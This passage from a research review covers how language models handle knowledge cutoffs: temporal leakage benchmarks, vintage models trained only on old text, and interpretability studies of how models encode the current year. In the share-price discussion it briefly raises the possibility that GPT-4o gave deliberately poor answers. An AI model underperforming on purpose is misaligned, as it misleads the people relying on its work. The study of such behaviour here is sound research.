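| With question-recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With self-recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Stating the cutoff helped more than recalling facts for two of the three models. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score. Asai and colleagues suggest that free reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff, and the model then returns to its present-day answer. DeepSeek-R1's success seems to conflict with this explanation, but training a model to reason differs from asking it to think step by step. The request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already trained to reason.

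The table also casts doubt on the original figure of 19.2 percent. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its counterfactual answer 14.4 percent of the time in the first study and 56.7 percent of the time in this one. On factual questions, the rate fell from 85.5 to 64.7 percent. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference, and the format may explain more. Gao and colleagues describe two options per question, but the follow-up must have used more, because a changed answer could still be wrong. Counterfactual questions were still harder than factual ones for all three models in the follow-up, but the gap was 8 to 17 points instead of more than 60.

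Asai and colleagues also tested how performance changes with the distance between the cutoff and the event. They chose 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth, and kept only events the model could date correctly. They then set cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. With the basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" 67.3 percent of the time when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and 74.9 percent when it fell nine years earlier. With both kinds of recall, the model averaged 89.5 percent over all ten distances.

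However, the right answer is "no" under all these cutoffs, so recall may only have made the model more likely to answer "no" in general. As with the ferrite rod antenna, the test also needs later cutoffs, for which the right answer is "yes".

### Training a model to criticise answers

Another remedy, which changes the model itself, builds on a benchmark from *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark first checks that a model can recall a later fact, then tests whether it reveals that fact when given an earlier cutoff date. Some questions ask for the exact date of an unpredictable event after the cutoff. Any model that gives the right date has leaked it, and the best response is to say that it doesn't know.

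These questions mostly reward withholding the answer. They name the event, so the prompt itself contains information from after the as-of date, and the model only has to notice that the date it remembers is later than that. The published example also contains a mistake. It asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, with an as-of date of 28 January 2012. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so the model should give the date.

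A model could avoid leakage by giving useless answers, so Liu and colleagues also measured quality for some tasks. In one task, the model predicts a share price a year ahead, and a prediction very close to the true price counts as leaked. An explicit instruction to use no later information reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6 to 7.2 percent. But the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491, more than the price of most of the shares. GPT-4o may have given deliberately poor answers. Or it may have successfully ignored later events, including the mid-2022 share splits at Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla. The splits cut the price of each share, so a model that ignored them would predict prices several times too high.

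Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, argue that training a model on good answers cannot solve the problem, because the same answer may be acceptable for one cutoff and not for another. A description of Twitter that mentions Elon Musk's purchase of the company is fine as of 2023 but not as of 2015. They therefore trained two small Qwen models to judge answers, using critiques written by GPT-5.4. Given a question, a cutoff and a possible answer, GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation of whether the answer used facts from after the cutoff, followed by a verdict. The training data included each date question with cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event, worded in two ways and placed before or after the question.

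In the test, the models answered without writing a critique. The table shows how often they leaked the date of an event and what share of their claims leaked when they wrote about a Wikipedia topic. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Event dates | Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.8% | 21.8% |
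| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on good answers | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% |

The result for event dates is impressive for such a small model, but the score counts only leaks, so a model that refused every request for a date would get a perfect score of zero. The Wikipedia result is more convincing because the researchers also checked accuracy, which rose from 61.7 to 66.2 percent, so the model wasn't just saying less. When they replaced the critiques with ones that checked only whether claims were true, leakage went back to 22.0 percent. The improvement therefore depended on teaching the model to judge whether claims were true as of a given date.

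The Wikipedia scores are approximate. In the original benchmark, a claim counts as leaked if it appears in the latest version of the article but not in the version from around the cutoff. Editors often add older facts after the cutoff, so a model can lose points for stating something that was already known at the time.

Small changes in the prompt also had large effects before training. The models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that it was that date. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question instead of after it. A model that reliably tracked the cutoff should treat these prompts alike. The commercial models had the most trouble with events just after the cutoff. GPT-5.4 leaked 49.6 percent of dates for events one day after the cutoff and 7.2 percent for events 30 days after it.

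### Characters who do not know how the story ends

Role-play requires the same skill when a character lives at a fixed point in a story. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. A model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, should not know who his wife is. Other questions are about past events, only some of which the character witnessed, so a model can't pass by claiming ignorance of everything.

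On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o correctly handled 90 percent of those about events its character had witnessed but only 46 percent of those about the character's future, despite an instruction in the prompt not to mention anything later. Ahn's team then had the model first work out where in the story the event belonged. If the event lay in the character's future, they added a warning to the prompt for the final answer. GPT-4o's score on future questions rose to 94.5 percent, while its score on witnessed events fell to 83 percent. The model could evidently already work out the order of events, but had not used that order when answering as the character.

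These are old models, and newer ones do much better on some questions of this kind. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models playing historical characters two kinds of question. For example, they might ask Shakespeare whether he knows what a smartphone is and, separately, what he does when his smartphone battery dies. GPT-4o recognised that the character would not know the modern concept but still answered the practical question in 65.0 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 4.5 percent.

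GPT-5.5 did far worse when the questions concerned people and characters from later times. For example, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, playing Shakespeare, who taught chess to Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*. In 87.8 percent of such cases, GPT-5.5 denied that its character knew the person but then failed to decline the question, usually by choosing the true answer. These questions are also anachronisms, since Beth Harmon's story takes place more than three centuries after Shakespeare's death, although Han and colleagues classify them as questions about a different fictional or historical world. GPT-5.5 may have learned that characters from the past don't know about later gadgets without applying the same reasoning to everything else that came later.

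Models can also fail to set aside information that has nothing to do with dates. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters who overheard a conversation in a language they didn't speak. The 11 open models usually stated correctly that the character couldn't understand the conversation, but still used its content in most replies. GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model, almost never used it. Good results could depend on trivial details, though. Gemma-4-31B never revealed speech that its character couldn't hear until Zhang changed the layout of the scene description, after which it did so about 62 percent of the time.

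The leaks stopped when Zhang replaced the hidden content with only what the character could observe. The same fix doesn't work for the Tokyo Olympics example, because the model learned about the pandemic in training and not from the prompt. The closest substitute is a model whose training data never mentioned the pandemic.

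## What can be learned from models trained only on old text?

A vintage model whose training text ends in 1913 has no later events to set aside, provided its builders kept later text out. A modern model answering as of 1913 has to hold back everything it was trained on about the First World War. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare this to the problem facing a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the Second World War.

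A model trained only on old text can serve as a control. Suppose a modern model, writing as if in 1913, predicts a long European war. If a model trained only on text from before that date makes the same prediction, the writing of the time was enough to suggest it. If it doesn't, leakage from later text becomes the more likely explanation for the modern model's prediction. The comparison works only if the older-text model was trained on nothing later and otherwise resembles the modern one, and both conditions are hard to meet.

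| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 | 260 billion tokens, English |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens, English |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | English |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1840 | 1.28 billion characters, Chinese |

GPT-1914, which Underwood's group used as a comparison for GPT-4o, is an earlier and smaller model of the same kind. Economists have built others for backtests, with recent cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists one family, ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

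### Talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model trained on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that year are out of copyright in the United States. A "modern twin" with the same architecture was trained with the same amount of computation, but on web pages.

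Talkie does worse than its twin on standard benchmarks. Removing the questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from bad transcription and a different mix of subjects in the training text. Software had to transcribe every page, and in their experiments a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer transcription systems that use language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, much as the models in Levchenko's study inserted medieval letters.

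The twin therefore differs from Talkie in more than the dates of its training text. Style alone can affect scores a good deal. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing the scenes with modern topics changed most scores very little. Rewriting the remaining scenes in the prose of around 1800 raised TypewriterLM's score from 36.2 to 40.0 percent and lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. A vintage model can thus look less capable than it is when the questions are written in modern English.

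### How later text gets into an old collection

Builders of these models usually select documents by the date in a library catalogue, so an entire modern document can enter the training data if its date is wrong. A correctly dated book can also contain later additions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Editors also add footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

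To catch such material, Levine and colleagues built a classifier based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. It scores each document as a whole by how anachronistic its phrases are for the period, and they drop documents that look too modern. A two-page modern preface in a long old book might contain too few anachronistic phrases to get the book dropped, though the researchers don't trace which documents the classifier missed.

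Some later text clearly got into Talkie's training data. When asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, gave his years in office as 1933 to 1937, and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong year. Those are the years of his first term, so the source may have been a misdated document from the 1930s. The released model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

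Two of TypewriterLM's leaks were traced to serials. The model's cutoff is 1913, but it correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. One of these facts appears in a yearly report on mineral resources that began in 1882, and the other in the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. A serial's catalogue date can be the year of its first volume, so the filter had accepted decades of later volumes.

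Open collections of old Chinese texts often lack publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had very little text from after 1644 but included twentieth-century material. The problem showed up when Liu gave the trained model a list of Qing dynasty reigns up to the one current in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first character of the next reign's name, although that reign began only in 1851.

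Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and removed paragraphs containing late names and dates. After retraining, the same character ranked 203rd. But a search for signs of later text that were not in the cleaning rules still found at least four books that were probably too late, prefaces from the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The four books make up only 0.05 percent of the collection, but Liu has no total for the other late text.

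### What a surprisal curve can show

In an early attempt to study how a vintage model anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal increased after 1930, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Talkie may have been able to partly predict the near future, because the 1930s still resembled the world described in its training data. But that data also contained some information about Roosevelt and the war, so leakage could have lowered surprisal for the same decades.

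The TypewriterLM team ran a similar test to check whether vintage models contain information from after their cutoffs. The test used History-Event, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Average surprisal per byte was higher for events after a model's cutoff than for events before it, by 41 percent for Talkie's base model and 40 percent for GPT-1900's, compared with the 30 percent already reported for TypewriterLM. Llama's surprisal rose by 42 percent, but that figure is based on only 38 events after its cutoff. Its curve over the whole period is therefore a better comparison, and it stays roughly flat.

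All the descriptions come from present-day Wikipedia, so differences in period style should matter less here than in a comparison of old and new books. But the scored text includes the sentence giving the year of the event. A model trained on text that seldom mentions "1964" will assign that number a low probability whatever happened that year, so part of the rise could come from the dates.

Liu's test avoids some of these problems by using a single history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911. To allow for passages that are difficult for any model, Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same text:

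r = (bits per character for Lüshi-1840) / (bits per character for the modern model)

This ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, which is 1.38 times as high. When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with four other modern models, the later ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01 times the earlier one.

The ratio rose gradually from a low of 0.88 for the 1770s and began rising faster in the 1820s, before the intended cutoff. The official chronicle of the reign from 1821 to 1850 was compiled in 1856, so a collection that ends in 1840 has little of the official record for its last two decades. The same delay must affect other vintage models, since most histories and biographies appear long after the events they describe. The curves for the English models also begin to rise shortly before their cutoffs. The training data for a model with a 1930 cutoff probably contains much more about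 the 1860s, relative to the late 1920s, than a well-informed reader in 1930 would expect.

Liu also trained three smaller models on collections with different end dates. The one ending in 1840 showed a rise of 33 percent. Adding later court records and some other books increased the text by 2.7 percent and cut the rise to 16 percent. The models with and without this added text stayed within 2 percent of each other for every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. This is good evidence that a model's surprisal depends on what its training text contains about a period.

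However, the method did not detect contamination. Surprisal rose by about 9 percent both for Liu's first model, whose training text was badly dated, and for the small model trained on text labelled as earlier than 1644. Nearly everything in the Qing dynasty was unfamiliar to both models, so 1840 made little difference, and the scattered modern passages in the first model's training text were too few to change the average. A surprisal curve can show that a model was trained on little text about a period, but not that it was trained on none.

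### Asking about the events directly

Leaks are easier to find by asking the models questions. The TypewriterLM team described each event without its year and asked the models whether they knew about it, what it was and when it happened. They used the 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could date correctly, and Gemini also graded the answers. An answer passed the strict standard if it gave the right year and some correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed standard required only the extra information.

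| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

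The leakage figures are low, but so is recall of events the models should be able to recall. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also recalled almost none of those events. Talkie's base model appears to leak less than its instruction-tuned version, but it also recalled far fewer events from before 1930, probably because it isn't trained to answer questions. TypewriterLM's relaxed leakage is lower than Talkie's, but higher relative to what each model could recall. The two leakage percentages represent about seven and nine events, so the difference between them means little.

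The average also doesn't show which years leaks are likely to be about. Talkie's post-cutoff questions cover 1931 to 2025, and its builders found leaks mainly about the 1930s and 1940s. Leaks about those decades matter most to someone using Talkie to study what people expected in 1930, but questions about later decades dilute them in the average. Results also vary between runs. Talkie's strict leakage score in the table is zero, but in an earlier run it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

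Questions like these test only facts. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that later social values could also leak into the model, and that detecting them would require eliciting and judging particular responses. Underwood's expert readers found that kind of judgment difficult.

### How training for conversation brings back modern habits

Turning the base model into a chatbot requires further training, but ordinary instruction data would teach it modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues instead made their first set of requests and replies from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias.

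The later stages relied on modern models. Talkie wrote replies to synthetic requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well they followed the instructions, and training made replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The builders then trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can influence how a vintage model writes without giving it any facts. If the judge rates tidy, organised answers higher, the vintage model will learn to produce them, and an earlier version of Talkie answered in lists after this training. The builders hope eventually to use vintage models as judges.

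The TypewriterLM team limited this influence with a rule about vocabulary. Every word of a training reply had to come from the historical passage behind it or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou":

words in the reply ⊆ words in the passage ∪ allowed function words

A program rejected any reply that broke the rule, allowing for transcription errors and small changes in word form. Claude Opus wrote instructions to match the first thousand replies, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write instructions for nearly 288,000 more replies. In direct comparisons, the version trained on the small set won 46.5 percent of the time against GPT-1900, whose builder had used replies written freely by modern models. By that standard, the restriction did little harm. Modern models still helped select the training pairs, so they could have affected which old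 sentences TypewriterLM learned to imitate.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a cheaper approach for models with recent cutoffs, in which GPT-5 nano filters ordinary instruction data and keeps only the examples it classifies as timeless. But the prompt defines time-sensitive facts as ones that could become outdated, so it counts "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because it will never stop being true. That fact about web software dates from 2022, so it shouldn't be in the training data for a model with a 2015 cutoff.

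### Questions about things that came later

A vintage model may not notice that it lacks a later fact. In the published examples, Talkie mostly guesses, denies or reinterprets, and rarely admits plainly that it doesn't know. The prompt in *Chronologic* offered "insufficient information" as a reply, but Talkie scored lower on factual questions than it would have by always giving that reply.

When someone asked Talkie about the world in 2026, it generated a description of a Europe with a billion people, iron railways, and steamships that linked London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, so this forecast is more like one from the 1850s. When asked about a second world war, Talkie generated the answer that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but its output also included a warning of "smouldering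 animosities" in Europe. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports that another user got a prediction of world war in 1936. Because the answers vary this much, a single striking prediction is weak evidence of what the old text implied.

Talkie can also reject an idea that later proved right. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic. Talkie answered "I think not" and added that logic has nothing to do with electricity, and most people in 1930 might have said the same. Claude Shannon established the link in the late 1930s, and digital computers depend on it.

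Reinterpretation happens when a later term looks like something familiar. "Computer" was a job title in 1930, and when a user asked about digital computers, Talkie's answer described people who calculate on their fingers. Liu gave both Chinese models a mid-nineteenth-century term for the train, literally "fire-wheel carriage". The badly dated model's answer identified it as what people now call a train. Lüshi-1840's answer was that the carriage gets its name from the force of fire, which could be guessed from the characters alone.

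A modern model can decline a question about the ferrite rod antenna as of 1924 because its training data covers the antenna's later invention. A vintage model lacks this advantage and would have to detect that the term is unfamiliar, but much else it could be asked about, including real things from its own period, is unfamiliar too. Training on encyclopedias and etiquette manuals may also make it less likely to decline, since such books rarely include admissions of ignorance.

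### Does old text place a model at a particular date?

The historian Benjamin Breen tested Talkie before its release. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post in his newsletter Res Obscura, he argues that the model doesn't reliably treat 1930, its training cutoff, as the present. Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When asked to name the US president, it sometimes gave Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930. Another answer named James Buchanan and described Lincoln as his expected successor.

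The second answer is wrong for 1930 but would fit late 1860 quite well. Talkie can apparently keep a few facts consistent within one reply, even when the period shifts by seventy years between replies. The prompt's wording also affects the period. Breen found that a prompt with an old-fashioned capital letter produced Victorian verse, while more modern wording moved the poem towards the 1920s.

The model's accounts of itself vary as well. In the online post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, its answer describes a man born in Virginia in 1856 who studied at Princeton and read law but never practised. Only some of these details match Woodrow Wilson. When Breen asked 70 times about its profession, age and home, the answers usually described a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or compositor. These are roughly the people whose writing reached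 print. Breen's later experiment, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, treats historical people and professions as Talkie's normal answers to "Who are you?".

Breen thinks the conversational training explains much of this. In his view, the base model represents the 1920s well, but training on manuals such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) made the chatbot more Victorian. That plausibly explains its manners, but it is a less certain explanation for the date, because the three other training books that the builders show are from about 1895, 1900 and 1914. People also write about events after a delay, which could shift the answers towards earlier, better-documented decades. Asking Talkie's base model to complete a sentence about the current year would help to separate these explanations.

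Underwood and colleagues found the opposite error. Talkie tended to sound too modern when a question called for nineteenth-century prose, probably because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period its training text covers. Like Breen, Underwood and colleagues argue that training only on pre-1930 text doesn't guarantee that a model learns the differences within that text. TypewriterLM, whose text covers two centuries, also mixes periods. It defined a train as a line of cars behind a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses.

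One partial reply to Breen is that nobody had told Talkie the date. David Duvenaud, one of its builders, noted that it runs without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and that such models aren't yet capable enough to work out their own cutoff. A person who had read a library of undated books might also struggle to say which year it was. But a model that needs to be told it is 1930 must then set aside what it learned from the text of 1860, and from any later text that leaked in, much as a modern model has to set aside the present. Training only on text from a single decade would reduce the problem but leave far less to learn from.

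### What the builders hope to learn

Levine and colleagues give several reasons for building vintage models that hold even if the models have no precise sense of the date. Nearly all modern models learn from the web, directly or through other models' output, so it is hard to tell which of their traits belong to language models in general. Talkie learned from very different text. It also can't have memorised a recent benchmark, which makes it useful for testing whether a model can learn something new. Talkie wrote some correct short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after being shown a few examples. In the best case, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples, but performance improved slowly with scale.

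Researchers can also use vintage models in experiments on people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present. The comparison can't show that the 1930 cutoff caused this, since Talkie is also smaller, less coherent and different in style. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. Liu's small models with and without the later court records are close to such a pair, but they are much too weak for conversation.

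In the most ambitious proposal, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with inventions patented after 1930, such as Sikorsky's helicopter and the photocopying process. They call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but that is too strong, because text about the United Nations leaked into the training data of at least one such model. One misdated physics textbook could invalidate the relativity test, whereas a few leaked sentences hardly change an average over thousands of events.

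## How do models represent time internally?

The evidence so far comes from what models write. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can also examine its internal computations while it processes a text, which might show whether anything inside it resembles a timeline.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in many small models). Each layer gives the token a new list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Later layers work from these numbers, so if earlier layers have linked a name to the 1860s, the activations must encode that link in some form.

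### Reading a date from activations

An internal probe is a simple classifier or formula that reads information from activations. To build one for dates, researchers collect the activations h for many names with known dates. They then find a set of weights w and a constant b that bring the result as close as possible to the right years:

predicted year = w · h + b

If the formula also works for names that played no part in fitting it, the activations contain information about dates.

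In the early and influential *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They then trained probes to predict each person's year of death from the models' internal activations. The probes explained 79 to 84 percent of the variation in year of death, depending on model size. They concluded that such models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

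However, a probe could succeed even if the model has no internal timeline, because people who lived at the same time appear in text alongside the same events and vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation with static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, without layers or any processing of context. The averaged vectors of the words in each name explained 42 to 57 percent of the variation in year of death. Vectors for specific people, built from Wikipedia, explained 80 percent, compared with 82 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on the same people.

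The dates are also less precise than they seem from these percentages, because the names span almost three thousand years. The probe on the 7-billion-parameter model had a median error of 95 years and could barely order people within a century, which is much too coarse to place the microphone after Gettysburg. But when Barenholtz left a whole block of death years out of the fitting, the probe on Llama-2 still explained 19 percent of the variation, while the static vectors did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 may therefore represent something more than shared vocabulary, and Barenholtz doesn't claim otherwise.

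Even a very accurate probe would not show that the model uses the date. The researcher chose the probe's weights, and perhaps no later layer of the model combines the activations in that way. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this.

### Changing activations to see what happens

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the output changes, which is called a causal intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single number inside Llama-2 that rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held that number at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted as most likely.

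Another kind of intervention switches off part of the model. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this with attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They looked for heads that mattered for facts tied to a year, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, but not for timeless facts. Switching off one such head in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini lowered the average probability of the right answer from 35.4 to 26.0 percent for dated facts and raised it slightly, from 59.8 to 60.6 percent, for timeless ones. The effect was smaller in the two other models, at about 3 to 4 points, so these heads contribute to recalling dated facts but aren't solely responsible for it.

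In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations for an earlier era and for the modern one, then added that difference to the activations while the model wrote. With the difference for Early Modern English, the model produced words such as "thou" and "hath", and the views it expressed moved towards those of the period. This would be a good way to separate period style from period content if the eras were narrower. Modern English begins in 1700 in this scheme, so the method puts an engineer of 1861 in the same era as one working today.

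### Two ways to find a model's current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of how models represent the present. It uses two methods to measure which year a model treats as the current one, one based on grammar and the other on direct questions.

The grammatical measure uses the unfinished sentence "In [year] there". For 1960, the natural next word is "was" or "were". For 2040, it is more likely to be "will". Let P(past) be the combined probability of "was" and "were", and P(future) that of "is", "are" and "will". The present tense counts as future here because "In 2025 there is" can introduce something that has yet to happen. The researchers then define:

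associative current year = the first year for which P(past) < P(future)

Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Year in the sentence | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 2022 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 2023 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The past tense is still ahead in 2023 and falls behind in 2024, so the associative current year is 2024.

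The other measure, the declarative current year, comes from ten prompts that ask for the year directly, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The researchers average the answers and round the result. If the same model answers 2023 eight times and 2024 twice, the average is 2023.2 and its declarative current year is 2023, so the two measures can disagree.

Across 13 base models, the year implied by tense differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, based on how well models predict dated versions of documents, was off by 2.71 years. The 0.85 figure makes the tense method look slightly better than it is, because five of the models had cutoffs in 2020 and the other eight in 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would have been off by only 1.15 years on average. The lack of overlap between the two groups is more convincing. Tense implied 2019 or 2020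 for all five older models and a year from 2021 to 2024 for all the others.

Models seem to learn which year to treat as the present from the tenses in their training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on OLMo2, a family of models whose training data is public. They counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in the data, and the counts implied a present year of 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The year implied by OLMo2-7B's own use of tense moved from 2022 to 2024 between the same two stages.

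OLMo2-1B began to state a consistent year only after it was trained on requests and replies. Before that training, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the new training data. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more and retrained the model, it consistently answered 2021. Learning to follow instructions was apparently enough to make the answer consistent, while the years in the data helped determine which year the model gave.

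The tense test could also show whether Talkie's base model treats the 1920s as past, which asking the chatbot for the year did not.

### A direction that switches the tense

To find out how OLMo2-7B chooses a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in its activations that controls the choice. They ran the model on two sentences, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They then replaced the first sentence's value along that direction with the second's, leaving everything else about 1960 in place. If u is the direction, with length 1, the new activations are:

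h(new) = h(1960) + (u · h(2040) − u · h(1960)) u

If the model now continues with "will" even though the prompt still contains 1960, this one value affects the tense. The researchers found a direction that worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction produced the expected tense in only 14 percent of pairs, which were the pairs where the tense should have stayed the same. They found no such direction in a model with random parameters, so the result depends on something OLMo2-7B learned.

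In the early layers, the direction seems to respond to any number that looks like a year. The researchers took values from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" and inserted them into the sentences about years. This worked every time at layer 4 but only 35 percent of the time by layer 22. *The Other Mind* (2025) describes a similar progression in other models, from early layers that represent a year mostly as a number to deeper ones that represent its distance from some reference time.

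This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because changing the value changed what the model wrote. But the experiment only tested tense, so it doesn't establish that the model has a timeline. A direction that marked each year as past or not past would produce the same result as one that placed the years in order.

The tense also depended on the year being written in digits. van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff of 2023, but the past tense remained more likely. This isn't conclusive, because the word "During" may encourage the past tense. In another test, they asked for the most recent holder of a title or host of an event, such as the latest city to stage the Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer current at their cutoff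 only 4 percent of the time and an older one 81 percent. So a model whose tense implies 2023 does not necessarily answer other questions as though it were 2023.

### Stating one year and implying another

If a model had one internal setting for the current year, telling it a new date should change both the year it states and the year implied by its use of tense. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt and tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a similar system prompt giving the year as 2023. The stated year matched the target in 94.6 percent of cases, while the year implied by tense matched in 1.7 percent (about six cases).

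Even those six matches were probably partly luck. The year implied by tense was always between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets. When the target was 1988, the model gave the year as 1988, but its tense implied 2022. It would therefore tend to write that something "was" the case in 2010, even though 2010 is 22 years after 1988.

Other models gave more mixed results:

| Model | Parameters | Stated year matched | Year implied by tense matched |
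|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, trained with a dated prompt | 1 billion | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2 | 7 billion | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

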